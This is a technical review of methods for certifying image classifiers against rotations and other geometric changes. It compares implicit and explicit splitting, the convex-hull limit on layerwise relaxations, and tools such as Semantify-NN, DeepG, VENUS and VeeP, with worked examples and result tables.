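It also changes how to read the levelling off at 50 degrees. At that point five images have passed completely, and extra sub-intervals can help only with the other five. The verifier never certified more than 2.4 degrees in total across those five. We can't tell from the averages whether the bounds were too loose for these images or the network makes an error at a small angle. But in the 200-image experiment, the grid search found errors on this network at an average of 49.76 degrees, so an average near 50 may be about as high as any verifier could get.

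The 200-image averages may have the same structure. A combined result of 46 degrees could mean that nearly half the images were certified up to 100 degrees and the rest for very little, in which case 46 degrees would not be the result for a typical image.

### How long the rotation proofs may have taken

Mohapatra and colleagues report running times only for shifts and for patches that cover part of the image, so their experiments show how much implicit splitting improves the certified angle but not how much time it saves. Timings by Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the time spent bounding the rotated image, which is one part of the rotation proofs. Sharing a cycle does not speed up that part.

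Semantify-NN's routine took 0.13 seconds to compute interval bounds for one MNIST image over one range of angles. Certifying 46 degrees in sub-intervals of 0.005 degrees would require about 9,200 of these computations, or 20 minutes per image. Yang and colleagues' routine would take about nine seconds for the same work on an ordinary processor. Implicit splitting needs bounds that are linear in the angle, not just intervals, so the actual times could be longer.

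### What later work did with the idea

No replication of the Semantify-NN rotation results appears to have been published, and no later verifier seems to have adopted implicit splitting. Yang and colleagues had the Semantify-NN code running but compared their certificates only with DeepG's. They explained that Semantify-NN is strictly less precise than DeepG and that, of their geometric changes that blend pixels, it handles only rotation.

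Later criticism has focused on the rotation layer. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that breaking the transformation into layers gives looser approximations than bounding it as a whole. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Certified geometric robustness* and also describe Semantify-NN as relying on interval bounds, although Mohapatra and colleagues report using CROWN for their fully connected networks. Neither criticism affects whether sub-intervals can usefully share a cycle, since a verifier could take tighter pixel bounds from a tool like DeepG and still merge the neurons' ranges across sub-intervals.

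Explicit splitting, by contrast, has become standard. Cohen and colleagues report that all the approaches they reviewed have a setting for how finely to split the range of angles, and that using more parts is a very effective way to gain precision. Slower tools, such as DeepG, split less because each part takes so long. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) also splits the range of rotation angles, for three-dimensional objects, and certifies each part separately. The templates of Fischer and colleagues let parts share some of the proof, but each part still has its own bounds.

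One reason for this preference may be that explicit splitting now takes much less time. Cohen and colleagues' verifier computes the same kind of pixel bounds as DeepG, but on a GPU and up to 526 times faster. Analysing the network has also become faster, at least for small networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, which generates code specialised to a single network to avoid repeating the same preparation for every part. On lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers, Scepter computed DeepPoly bounds for a median of 6.27 million parts per second, about 5.4 times as many as the general-purpose library auto_LiRPA. Image classifiers are much larger than these controllers, and rotation adds the work of bounding the pixels, so a verifier would process far fewer parts per second in a rotation proof.

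## Why do finer implicit splits stop helping?

In the rotation experiments, the first few sub-intervals often raised the certified angle steeply, and later ones added little. The bound that one certification cycle computes falls below the true smallest margin over an explicit interval for three reasons. First, the rotation layer's lines don't follow the pixel curves exactly. Second, the same lines have to bound the classifier's activation functions over the whole interval. Third, a cycle can succeed only if the network is right on every weighted average of the rotated images, including averages that no rotation produces. Sub-intervals remove the rotation layer's error, along with any looseness it causes in later layers, but they don't remove the other two losses.

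### The rotation layer's error runs out

Cutting an explicit interval into n equal sub-intervals divides the rotation layer's largest error by about n² where the pixel weights are smooth, and by about n where they have a corner. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first few sub-intervals. Where the weights are smooth, five sub-intervals leave 4% of the original error, ten leave 1% and twenty leave 0.25%. At the corners, they leave 20%, 10% and 5%.

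The last 1% of the error can still matter if the original error is large compared with the margin, as it is for rotation. With tighter pixel lines, such as DeepG's, Semantify-NN would need fewer sub-intervals to reach its best bound, but that bound would be about the same because both sets of lines converge to the same pixel curves as the sub-intervals narrow.

### The shared lines keep their error

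A merged range has to contain every value that its neuron takes over the explicit interval. In the classifier's first layer, it shrinks toward the exact range of those values as the sub-intervals narrow, but can't shrink past it. If a neuron's value runs from −1 to 1 as the image turns, the upper line for its ReLU is 0.5 too high at zero, however many sub-intervals the verifier uses. In deeper layers, the merged range usually stops shrinking while it is still wider than the true one, because the slack from the earlier shared lines remains.

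DeepG's method for bounding a single pixel has a similar limit. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, DeepG fits one lower line to the pixel's values at sampled angles, then lowers the line until it is valid at every angle. To find how far to lower it, DeepG cuts the range of angles into parts, estimates the worst violation on each, and keeps cutting the part with the worst estimate until that part is narrow enough. More cuts bring the correction closer to the smallest valid one, but a gap remains between the line and the pixel's values because a straight line can't follow a curve.

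### A cycle that succeeds also certifies the averages

Mohapatra and colleagues prove a more general limit (Theorem 3.1). If one certification cycle proves that the network classifies a set of images correctly, then the network also correctly classifies every pixel-by-pixel weighted average of those images (their convex hull).

The proof goes through the verifier's computation layer by layer. Let y and z be two images in the set, and let x be their average, (y + z)/2.

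1. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its value at x is halfway between its values at y and z. Both of those lie in the neuron's pre-activation range, so the value at x does too. The neuron's two lines are valid everywhere in that range, and therefore at x.
2. Now take a neuron in a later layer, and suppose that all the earlier lines hold at x. The verifier has used those lines to derive a lower bound on the neuron's value of the form A·x + b, with the same A and b for every image. Because this bound is linear, its value at x is the average of its values at y and z. The verifier set the lower limit of the pre-activation range no higher than either of them, so the neuron's value at x is at or above that limit. The same argument works for the upper limit, so this neuron's lines hold at x as well.
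3. At the output, the verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin. It is positive at y and at z, because the proof succeeded. Its value at x is the average of two positive numbers, so the margin at x is positive.

Nothing changes if the weights are unequal or if there are more than two images, so the result covers the whole hull.

The theorem implies that if the network gives even one weighted average of the rotated images a label other than the original image's label, no cycle can certify the interval those rotated images came from, however many sub-intervals it uses. This is true even when the different label is justified.

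Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate this with two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. An ideal network would label both copies 3 and the average 8. A cycle that certified the two copies together would also prove that the average is a 3, which is false, so the copies need separate cycles. With a half turn, for example, the original 3 is open on the left and the rotated 3 is open on the right, so overlaying them forms the two loops of an 8.

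Step 2 relies on the verifier computing its pre-activation ranges by concretising the shared linear bounds. If a verifier took tighter ranges from another source, those ranges could exclude the average, and the theorem would no longer apply to that verifier.

Taking the convex hull adds images only when the original set is not convex. If each pixel varies independently within its own interval, the set is already convex. Changing the saturation moves the image along a straight line until some pixel reaches the end of the saturation scale, so up to that point the hull adds nothing either. Rotation moves the image along a curve, and the curvature has a larger effect over a wider range of angles. If the pixel values are smooth functions of the angle with second derivative at most M, every image in the hull of an interval of width w differs from some actual rotated image by at most Mw²/8 at each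 pixel. Halving the explicit interval therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

### An example that no number of sub-intervals can prove

Take an image of two pixels, x₁ = t and x₂ = t², with t between −1 and 1, and a network whose margin is

|x₁| − x₂ + 0.5.

The network computes |x₁| as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁). On the actual images, the margin is |t| − t² + 0.5. Since t² is never larger than |t| in this range, the margin is smallest at t = −1, 0 and 1, where it equals 0.5, so the network classifies every image correctly.

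The images lie on a parabola, and their convex hull is the region between the parabola and the horizontal line x₂ = 1. It contains the point (0, 1), the average of the images at t = −1 and t = 1. The margin there is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so by the theorem, no single cycle can certify the whole range.

The verifier's calculation gives the same result. The input to each ReLU runs from −1 to 1 however finely the verifier splits t, so the verifier uses the flat lower line y = 0 for each. The bound on the margin is then 0.5 − x₂, which equals −0.5 at t = 1, where x₂ = 1. Tilting the lower lines doesn't help, because it can only replace |x₁| with cx₁ for some c from −1 to 1, and any nonzero c raises the bound at one end of the range and lowers it at the other.

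If the verifier explicitly splits the input interval at t = 0, both neurons are stable on each side. On the right half, |x₁| equals t exactly and the chord gives x₂ ≤ t, so the margin is at least t − t + 0.5 = 0.5. By symmetry, the left half has the same bound. Two cycles therefore give the exact answer, which one cycle could not give even with a million sub-intervals.

A cut elsewhere, such as at 0.3, can also work. The left interval, from −1 to 0.3, still contains the corner of |x₁|, but its hull contains the point (0, 0.3), where the margin is 0.2, so the hull no longer rules out a proof. CROWN's rule gives the lower line −x₁ for |x₁| here, and the resulting bound is smallest at t = 0.3, where it equals −0.3 − 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.11.

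| Range of t | True minimum | Minimum over the hull | Bound from one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the hull causes a loss of 0.3, and the choice of shared lines adds another 0.09. Adding sub-intervals doesn't change any of the bounds in the last column, because the chord for t² is exact at the ends of each range, where the worst case occurs.

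The earlier example with f, whose bound stuck at 2.222, is the opposite case. The function f equals the larger of p + q and 2q, and neither can exceed 2 when both pixels are at most 1. The maximum over the hull is therefore 2, which is also the true maximum, so the whole excess of 0.222 comes from the shared line. A better relaxation could remove that excess in one cycle, but no linear relaxation could remove the excess for |t| − t² + 0.5 in one cycle.

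Sub-intervals still enlarge the part of the range that a failed cycle proves. Without them, the bound in this example is −0.5 at every t. As their number grows, the bound approaches 0.5 − t², which is positive for t between about −0.707 and about 0.707. No wider symmetric range can be proved, because the average of the images at these two endpoints is (0, 0.5), where the margin is zero.

### The same limit inside the network

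The hull theorem treats the rotation layer as one block and the classifier as another. Mao and colleagues prove a version for a cut at any layer. Suppose a network first applies f₁ and then f₂, and let X be the input set. A layerwise relaxation is one whose constraints each involve only neighbouring layers. Their Lemma 3.2 states that its lower bound is never higher than

the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁(X).

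The constraints on f₁ describe a convex set that contains all its outputs, and therefore their convex hull. The constraints on later layers must allow every point in that set, so they can't exclude any of them. The lemma holds even for the tightest layerwise relaxation, which treats all the neurons in a layer jointly. With the rotation layer as f₁ and the classifier as f₂, the lemma gives the same limit as the theorem of Mohapatra and colleagues. Mao and colleagues work with ReLU networks, but the reasoning about f₁ requires only that the constraints enclose its outputs in a convex set.

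The cut can also come after a hidden layer, so the bound can be loose even when the input set is convex. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a triangle with two thin arms, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this shape. But the midpoint of the tips is (1, 1), where the value is 0, so any layerwise relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 or less.

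Their Theorem 3.3 says that this error can be as large as one likes. For one parameter t between −1 and 1, they use a first layer that outputs ReLU(t + 1) and ReLU(t). As t increases, the pair moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The straight line between the two ends passes through (1, 0.5), which the pair itself never reaches. The rest of the network computes

2T(|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 0.5|),

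for any positive number T. Its true minimum is T, but it is zero at (1, 0.5), so the bound is at least T too low. Part of this is only a matter of scale, since a larger T multiplies the true values as well. Mao and colleagues therefore also prove that the ratio between the width of the computed range and the width of the true range can be arbitrarily large.

Relaxing all L layers together is exact, because the relaxation then uses the hull of the input-output graph itself. But Theorem 4.2 shows that relaxing any fixed share of the layers below 100% together still fails for some networks. The proof takes a network on which layerwise relaxations fail and inserts layers between f₁ and f₂ that pass their inputs through unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but no group of layers relaxed together now reaches from f₁ to f₂. For example, if f₁ and f₂ have four layers in total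 and the relaxation covers 90% of the depth at a time, inserting 46 layers is enough, because the padded network has 50 layers and the relaxation covers only 45 at once.

These theorems prove that bad networks exist by constructing artificial examples. They don't show how large the loss is on a trained digit classifier, which has no padding of this kind. An earlier paper, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, found in experiments that even the best relaxation of each neuron on its own gave loose bounds on all the ReLU networks it tested. It also pointed out that this need not matter if training can produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate.

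### Do trained networks get averages wrong?

The hull can block a proof only if a trained network misclassifies some average of images that it classifies correctly one by one. This does happen with averages of different images. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took random photographs that a network had put in the same class and averaged them with random weights. The average stayed in the class about 80% of the time with two photographs, but usually left it with five or more. They also found that a path of correctly classified images could always join two images of the same class, even where the straight line between them left the class. Similarly, the curved path formed by an interval of rotations can stay in the right class while a straight line between two of the rotated images leaves it.

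In other tests, most straight lines between two images of the same class stayed in that class, but some left it. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89% of the lines between pairs of correctly classified ships stayed in the ship class. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that lines from a training image to a test image of the same class sometimes cross several other classes.

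The average may also truly belong to another class, as with the 3s. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, show blended digits that look like a handwritten 8, including an equal mixture of a 1 and a 5. They found that training a network on blends that look like a different real digit can make it worse.

All these averages combine different images, which are usually much further apart than two slightly different rotations of one image. The widest explicit interval in the Semantify-NN experiments is 3 degrees. Rotating a 28-by-28 image by that much moves a point 14 pixels from the centre by only 0.73 pixels, and rotating it by half a degree moves the point by 0.12 pixels. An average of digits rotated by such similar angles looks like a slightly blurred copy of the digit, which a person would still recognise. The picture of the two 3s proves that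 a limit exists for wide intervals, but it is a poor guide to intervals of a few degrees. There, the hull could prevent a proof only if the network misclassified a slightly blurred digit. That would be a different kind of failure, but it is possible, since changes too small for people to notice can change a network's answer.

### Checking the explanation against the rotation results

Mohapatra and colleagues observe that adding sub-intervals stops helping beyond a point, and say that their theorem "could explain" why they failed to certify wide explicit intervals. Their results on ten images don't establish whether it does, and some of them suggest that the rotation layer's error is the cause instead.

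The theorem implies that every successful cycle proves that the hull of its interval contains no error against the rival class checked in that cycle. With explicit intervals of 3 degrees and 20 sub-intervals, three of the ten images probably passed every cycle up to 100 degrees, so the hulls of their 3-degree intervals contained no such error. Results for this setting were still improving fast when the experiment ended.

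Some of the plateaus were also temporary. With explicit intervals of 1.2 degrees, the average stayed at 40 degrees for 8, 10 and 15 sub-intervals, then rose to 50 with 20. A plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the method has reached its limit.

The width of the sub-intervals predicts when this last step happens. For explicit intervals from 0.3 to 1.2 degrees, the average reached 50 degrees in every setting with sub-intervals of 0.067 degrees or narrower, and in none with sub-intervals of 0.075 degrees or wider. If the hull or the shared lines had been the obstacle, the width of the explicit intervals should have mattered. The pattern fits a single image that passes once the rotation layer's error is small enough. With explicit intervals of 1.5 degrees, the average stayed at 40 degrees for 10, 15 and 20 sub-intervals, but even 20 sub-intervals are each 0.075 degrees wide, so this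 plateau may be temporary too.

There is some sign that sharing a cycle among more sub-intervals also made some images lose their certificates at 3 degrees. Either the shared lines or the hull could have caused this, and narrower sub-intervals might have made up for it.

In the 200-image experiment, the certified angle was also still growing at ten sub-intervals, the most that Mohapatra and colleagues tried without explicit splitting. Increasing the number from five to ten roughly doubled the angle on the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks and raised it by 27% to 75% on the MNIST networks.

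### An experiment that would separate the causes

The quickest way to check whether the rotation layer caused the plateau at 40 degrees is to repeat the 1.5-degree setting with 25 sub-intervals, each 0.06 degrees wide. If the average rises to 50 degrees, the rotation layer was the cause; if it stays at 40, something else is limiting it.

A fuller test would record the lower bound on the margin in each cycle, rather than just whether the proof succeeded. It would start with an explicit interval on which the proof fails and repeatedly double the number of sub-intervals from 20 to 160. Most of the extra computation would be in the rotation layer. If the bound rises above zero, slow convergence caused the earlier failure. If it levels off below zero, the rotation layer is no longer the main problem, and either the hull or the shared lines must be responsible.

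One way to look for an error in the hull is to check the straight line between two rotated images, starting with the images at the two ends of the interval. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method, ExactLine, that computes a ReLU network's output exactly at every point of such a line. It follows the line through each layer and cuts it wherever a neuron switches on or off. The output changes linearly between cuts, so the smallest margin along the line lies at a cut or an end. The method often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. It is also more reliable than sampling. On one line through the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, ExactLine found a stretch, missed by the sampled points, where the network advised a strong left turn amid advice to turn weakly left.

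A single negative margin on the line would show, by the theorem, that the interval cannot be verified with any number of implicit sub-intervals. Finding none would be less conclusive, because the hull also contains averages of three or more rotated images, and Fawzi and colleagues found that averages of many images leave the class far more often than averages of two.

Proving that the whole hull is safe requires a verifier that takes the hull as its input set. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses such hulls, built from an original image and several altered versions, to model changes such as motion blur or dust on a lens. For rotation, one could take 21 images spaced 0.15 degrees apart across a 3-degree interval and use their weights in a weighted average as the verifier's inputs, with an extra affine layer to turn the weights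 into pixels. The hull of these 21 images doesn't quite cover the full hull, so each pixel would need an allowance for the angles in between. On the smooth parts of the pixel curves, this allowance is 1/400 of the limit Mw²/8 for the full interval.

A complete verifier could then answer the question, if it finished in time. If it found a counterexample that is a weighted average of rotated images, the explicit interval would have to be narrower. If it instead proved the hull safe while the bound from implicit splitting stayed below zero, the shared lines would be the cause.

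## Can a single verifier call be tightened in other ways?

Implicit splitting gives the verifier a closer description of the rotated images, but the verifier still uses shared lines inside the network, and a successful proof still has to cover averages of the images. Other methods for proving more in one call either bound each pixel with more or better-placed lines, or bound several neurons together.

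### One pair of lines for the whole transformation

Semantify-NN's rotation layer is a chain of simple operations, and the verifier relaxes each one separately. Batten and colleagues object that the errors add up along the chain. DeepG, the 2019 verifier by Balunović and colleagues, avoids this by treating each pixel's value as a single function of the angle and bounding it with one line below and one above.

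Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method on one pixel of a handwritten digit that is rotated by up to 45 degrees. They sample five angles between 0.1 and 0.7 radians, over which the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. A linear program then finds the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. Of all the lines that stay below the five samples, this one has the smallest average gap to them. It may rise above the curve at angles they did not sample. A search that uses a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change finds that the largest violation is between 0.08 and 0.10. Lowering the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, makes it a valid lower bound at every angle.

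They also tested how much precision the operation-by-operation approach loses. For shifts, scaling and shearing, they wrote linear bounds for each operation in the chain and passed the resulting pixel bounds to DeepPoly. This certified 14%, 23% and 12% of the images, while DeepG's bounds certified 90%, 75% and 38%. The test supports the objection to SP-layers, although it did not include rotation or narrow sub-intervals. Implicit splitting also reduces this loss, because each operation's error shrinks as the sub-intervals narrow.

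DeepG's lines approach the best possible pair as the number of samples grows and the search tolerance shrinks. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with 5% scaling, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 left an average gap of 0.010 between the two lines and certified 96.5% of the images. Using 10,000 samples and a much finer tolerance reduced the gap only to 0.005 and certified 98.2%, while the running time rose from 1.2 to 46 seconds. Reducing the gap much further requires a narrower range or more lines.

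### Several lines for each pixel

Batten and colleagues use more lines. Their lower bound on a pixel is the maximum of q lines, and their upper bound is the minimum of q lines:

max over j of (w_jθ + b_j) ≤ pixel value at θ ≤ min over j of (v_jθ + c_j).

The method finds the lower lines by sampling the angles and dividing their range into q sub-domains. A small linear program fits one line to each sub-domain. It minimizes the average gap over the samples in that sub-domain but requires the line to stay below the samples in the whole range. The bound at each angle is the highest of the lines, so a line that rose above the curve outside its own sub-domain would make the bound invalid there. A search like DeepG's then finds how far to lower the lines so that they hold at every angle. The method finds the upper lines the same way.

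The result depends on where the sub-domains meet. Batten and colleagues prove that some choice of sub-domains makes the separate programs as good as fitting all the lines together, but finding that choice is hard. With two segments, they first fit one lower line and one upper line. For the lower bound, they then split the range at the sampled angle where the pixel value is furthest below the upper line.

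The function t² on [−1, 1] illustrates the gain from the extra lines. The best single lower line, y = 0, has an average gap of 1/3. With a cut at 0, the two programs give the tangents t − 0.25 and −t − 0.25. Their maximum, |t| − 0.25, reduces the average gap to 1/12. The upper bound does not improve. A minimum of lines is concave, so if it is at least 1 at both ends, it is at least 1 everywhere in between.

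### Results with two segments

Batten and colleagues compared two segments with single lines on 50 random MNIST images. They called the verifier VENUS once per image, without explicit splitting and with a limit of 30 minutes. VENUS is a complete tool that uses mixed-integer linear programming to search over which ReLUs are active. Each cell in the table gives the result with single lines, then with two segments. The last column includes images on which VENUS timed out.

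| Network | Change | Proved (%) | Counterexample (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Rotation, 5° | 26 / 28 | 74 / 72 | 0.7 / 3.7 |
| Two layers | Shearing, 0.2 | 20 / 26 | 80 / 74 | 1.2 / 12 |
| Six layers | Rotation, 15° | 0 / 2 | 12 / 32 | 1,602 / 1,253 |
| Six layers | Shearing, 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 68 | 1,591 / 778 |
| Convolutional | Rotation, 10° | 20 / 48 | 2 / 0 | 1,447 / 1,044 |
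| Convolutional | Shearing, 0.2 | 18 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 1,548 / 1,044 |

The convolutional network gained most. The number of images with a proof rose from 10 to 24 for rotation, from 0 to 5 for scaling and from 0 to 16 for shifts. The lower average times probably come from fewer timeouts. With two segments, VENUS left 52% of the rotations undecided, and if each of those took the full 30 minutes, they account for 936 seconds of the 1,044-second average.

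The two-layer network gained little on rotation and nothing on scaling or shifts, while every test took longer. Batten and colleagues say the gains were limited because this network tolerates only small changes, over which the pixel curves are almost straight, and because it has few layers in which better input bounds can compound.

Two segments fit best when a pixel's curve has one sharp corner. If the curve has many corners, the two lines end up with nearly the same slope and work little better than one. Measured by enclosed area, the advantage of two segments over a single line kept growing up to 15 degrees for rotation, but peaked at a magnification of 1.25 for scaling.

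### One call or many

Explicit splitting also tightens pixel bounds, but Batten and colleagues argue that calling a verifier for every part can take too long. Their method solves a few extra linear programs per pixel and then calls the verifier once. They say this is much more efficient than explicit splitting when the verifier is tight.

This argument assumes that one call on a wide range takes less time than several calls on narrow ones. A complete verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, and a wide range makes more neurons unstable. On the convolutional network, one call per image did not settle half of the 10-degree rotations within 30 minutes.

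Batten and colleagues themselves used ten explicit intervals for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. (They describe the intervals as 3 degrees wide, but ten intervals must each be 6 degrees wide to cover this range.) On a different convolutional network, trained against rotations and pixel noise, the ten calls together took 28.3 seconds per image. Of the 98 correctly classified images, DeepG had certified 86. VENUS certified 89 with single lines and 91 with two segments, so the stronger verifier contributed slightly more than the extra segments. On CIFAR-10, with small rotations and shears and four explicit intervals, the stronger verifier raised the certified share from 54.2% to 65.0%, and the second segment added one percentage point. Batten and colleagues attribute that small gain to the intervals being narrow.

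Cohen and colleagues later used the same 30-degree benchmark to compare better bounds with narrower intervals. Their GPU implementation computes DeepG's single-line bounds and passes them to CROWN instead of to a complete verifier.

| Pixel bounds | Width of explicit intervals | Images certified, of 98 | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two segments, complete verifier | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Single lines, CROWN | 6° | 86 | 1.14 |
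| Single lines, CROWN | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

Narrowing the intervals from 6 degrees to 1 certified 12 more images, while two segments and a complete verifier at 6 degrees certified only 5 more. The times are not directly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues could not run the piecewise method and took its figures from the 2024 paper, which used an ordinary processor. They also used fewer samples and a coarser search at 1 degree than at 6, which partly explains why the narrower intervals took less time. The difference in certified images does not depend on the hardware, and explicit splitting did better here by that measure.

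Avoiding repeated calls matters more when each call is slow. For a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, Balunović and colleagues report that computing the pixel bounds took 25 seconds and running the verifier took 528 seconds. But a complete verifier would be hard to run on a network of that size, so a single call would have to use a faster, looser verifier.

### What a complete verifier can recover

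Piecewise bounds and implicit splitting both use sub-domains to describe the rotation more closely, then make one pass through the network. In implicit splitting, each line needs to hold only on its own sub-interval, whereas each line in Batten's piecewise bounds must hold over the whole range, which makes the described set convex.

Because the set is convex and contains every rotated image together with its angle, it also contains every weighted average of these pairs, however many segments are used. As q grows, the bounds on each pixel approach the convex hull of that pixel's curve. The convex hull limit therefore applies to the input description itself, and even a complete verifier can succeed only if the network is correct on all the averages.

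The set can also contain images that are not averages of rotated ones, because the bounds constrain each pixel separately. Suppose two pixels have the values t² and 1 − t², with t between −1 and 1. Their sum is 1 in every rotated image, and therefore in every average of them. But at t = 0, the piecewise bounds allow each pixel any value from 0 to 1, however many segments they have, so the sum can range from 0 to 2. With 20 sub-intervals, implicit splitting bounds the sum between 0.9975 and 1.0025.

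Passing the input description to a complete verifier can give a tighter bound than implicit splitting can. In the earlier example with f = ReLU(p − q) + 2q, where p = t² and q = t, implicit splitting could not get the upper bound below 2.222, although the true maximum is 2. Using two segments for p with the ordinary linear relaxation of the ReLU also gives 2.222. A complete verifier considers the ReLU's two cases separately and finds the exact maximum.

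It cannot do the same for the margin |x₁| − x₂ + 0.5 with x₁ = t and x₂ = t². The piecewise bounds allow the point (0, 1), where the margin is −0.5. A complete verifier would correctly report that point as a counterexample within the set, but no value of t produces it.

Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments. On the two-layer network with shearing, VENUS reported counterexamples for 80% of images with single lines and for 74% with two segments, and it proved the rest. If the same 50 images were in both tests, at least three had a counterexample under the looser bounds and a proof under the tighter ones. Those counterexamples cannot have been real, because a sound proof covers every real sheared image. A user should therefore check that some actual angle or shear reproduces the error before treating the network as faulty.

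### Bounding several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link neurons, whereas the triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU alone. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. If x lies in [−1, 1] and the verifier bounds the two ReLUs separately, one can be 0.5 while the other is 0, so the verifier bounds the difference only to [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the constraint that the two outputs are equal gives exactly 0.

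The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. Its ReLU's output can never exceed 1 − x₂, and adding that constraint gives the exact bound of 1 in a single call, without the diagonal cut that the network would otherwise need. Mao and colleagues extend the idea to the largest of d numbers by comparing them one after another. With these joint constraints, an exact answer requires no split, whereas branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations requires 2^(d−1) subproblems, or 512 for ten numbers.

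These constraints take a lot of computation to find on a real network. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore generate them for only two or three neurons at a time, all from one layer. They choose the neurons with a rule adapted from branch and bound, which estimates where the ordinary relaxation is loosest. To find a valid constraint, they bound a combination of the chosen neurons separately for each pattern of active and inactive states, and keep the weakest of these bounds. This is a small split whose results they merge before the main search begins, much as implicit splitting merges the ranges from its sub-intervals.

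They added the method to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries about MNIST networks, with just under four hours for each query.

| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time on solved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 |
| Joint constraints for a few neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

On four of the six networks, constraining nearly all the neurons took so long that Marabou solved fewer queries than with no joint constraints. On a network with sigmoid functions, it solved 18 of 36 queries either way. On a network with multiplication and softmax functions, it solved all 36 with nearly all the neurons constrained, compared with 29 for the selective version. The joint constraints shortened the search, but Marabou still split neurons after computing the initial bounds.

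All 344 queries let pixels vary independently, so the experiment does not show how much joint constraints would help with rotation. Such constraints could reduce the loss from the shared lines, but they could not exclude averages of the rotated images, because even the tightest relaxation of each layer must include those averages.

### Copying the input through every layer

Mao and colleagues propose a way around the limit for layerwise relaxations. They show in Theorem 5.1 that for every ReLU network and every convex polytope of inputs, there is an equivalent network on which the tightest layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds. They construct it by giving each hidden layer extra neurons that carry a copy of the input. A ReLU can pass a value t through unchanged if the network first subtracts a lower limit u and adds it back afterwards, since ReLU(t − u) + u = t whenever t ≥ u. For a 784-pixel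 image, this adds 784 neurons per hidden layer. The larger problem is that the relaxation has to compute the convex hull of a whole layer's behaviour, which they call "potentially intractable".

The copies do not appear to remove the limit, though. In the paper's example for Theorem 3.3, the true minimum is T, but the later layers compute 0 at (1, 0.5), halfway between the first layer's outputs at the two ends of the range. With a copy of t, those two outputs become (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (0, 1, 0.5), where the later layers still compute 0, so the lower bound is at most 0. The paper's Lemma 3.2 gives the same result, since it also applies to the enlarged network.

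A different equivalent network does give the exact bound. As a function of t, the output equals

T + 2T·ReLU(−t) + 4T·ReLU(t − 0.5),

which takes one hidden layer. Each ReLU is at least 0, so even a single-neuron relaxation gives the exact lower bound, T. The theorem may therefore be true even though the copying construction does not prove it. But writing the network in this form requires knowing where its output bends, and finding those bends is most of the work of an exact proof.

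Rotation adds another obstacle, because the theorem requires the input set to be a convex polytope and the rotated images form a curve. If the verifier encloses the curve in a polytope, that polytope also contains averages of the rotated images, and rewriting the classifier cannot remove them from the input set.

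## How wide should explicit intervals be, and how many sub-intervals should each contain?

No single verifier call handles a wide rotation well, so a user has to choose a width for the explicit intervals and a number of sub-intervals for each. Researchers have tested several ways to choose the width. Nobody appears to have published a method for choosing the two together, but a simple formula for the amount of computation shows how they trade off.

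### The width of explicit intervals

An explicit interval that is too wide makes the proof fail and wastes most of the time used on it, while one that is too narrow can be proved but covers less than the same cycle could have. The best width changes along the range because the verifier can prove more per cycle where the margin is large. An even grid can't adapt, and branch and bound adapts only after failing on wider intervals.

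Suppose every cycle takes the same time and intervals of width w always pass. Covering 2w with two of these intervals takes two cycles. Trying the whole 2w first takes one cycle if it passes and three if it fails and has to be split in two. Trying the wider interval first therefore saves time on average if it passes in more than half of cases.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, present a system called VeeP that predicts a good width before each run. It aims for the highest proof velocity, which is the certified width divided by the time the verifier took. A failed run has a velocity of zero. For successful runs, they found that velocity closely follows

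V = a·d·exp(−b·d),

where d is the width and VeeP fits the constants a and b to earlier runs. The factor d is there because a wider interval certifies more. The exponential is there because their verifier, GPUPoly, does extra refinement work when its bounds get loose, so its running time grows with the width.

The velocity peaks at d = 1/b. At that width, a run takes about 2.7 times as long as a run on a very narrow interval. If b is 2 per degree, for example, the best width is 0.5 degrees, unless the proof fails at that width. On small networks the running time hardly depends on the width, so b is close to zero and the best choice is the widest interval that passes. The same applies to a plain CROWN cycle, which does roughly the same work for any width.

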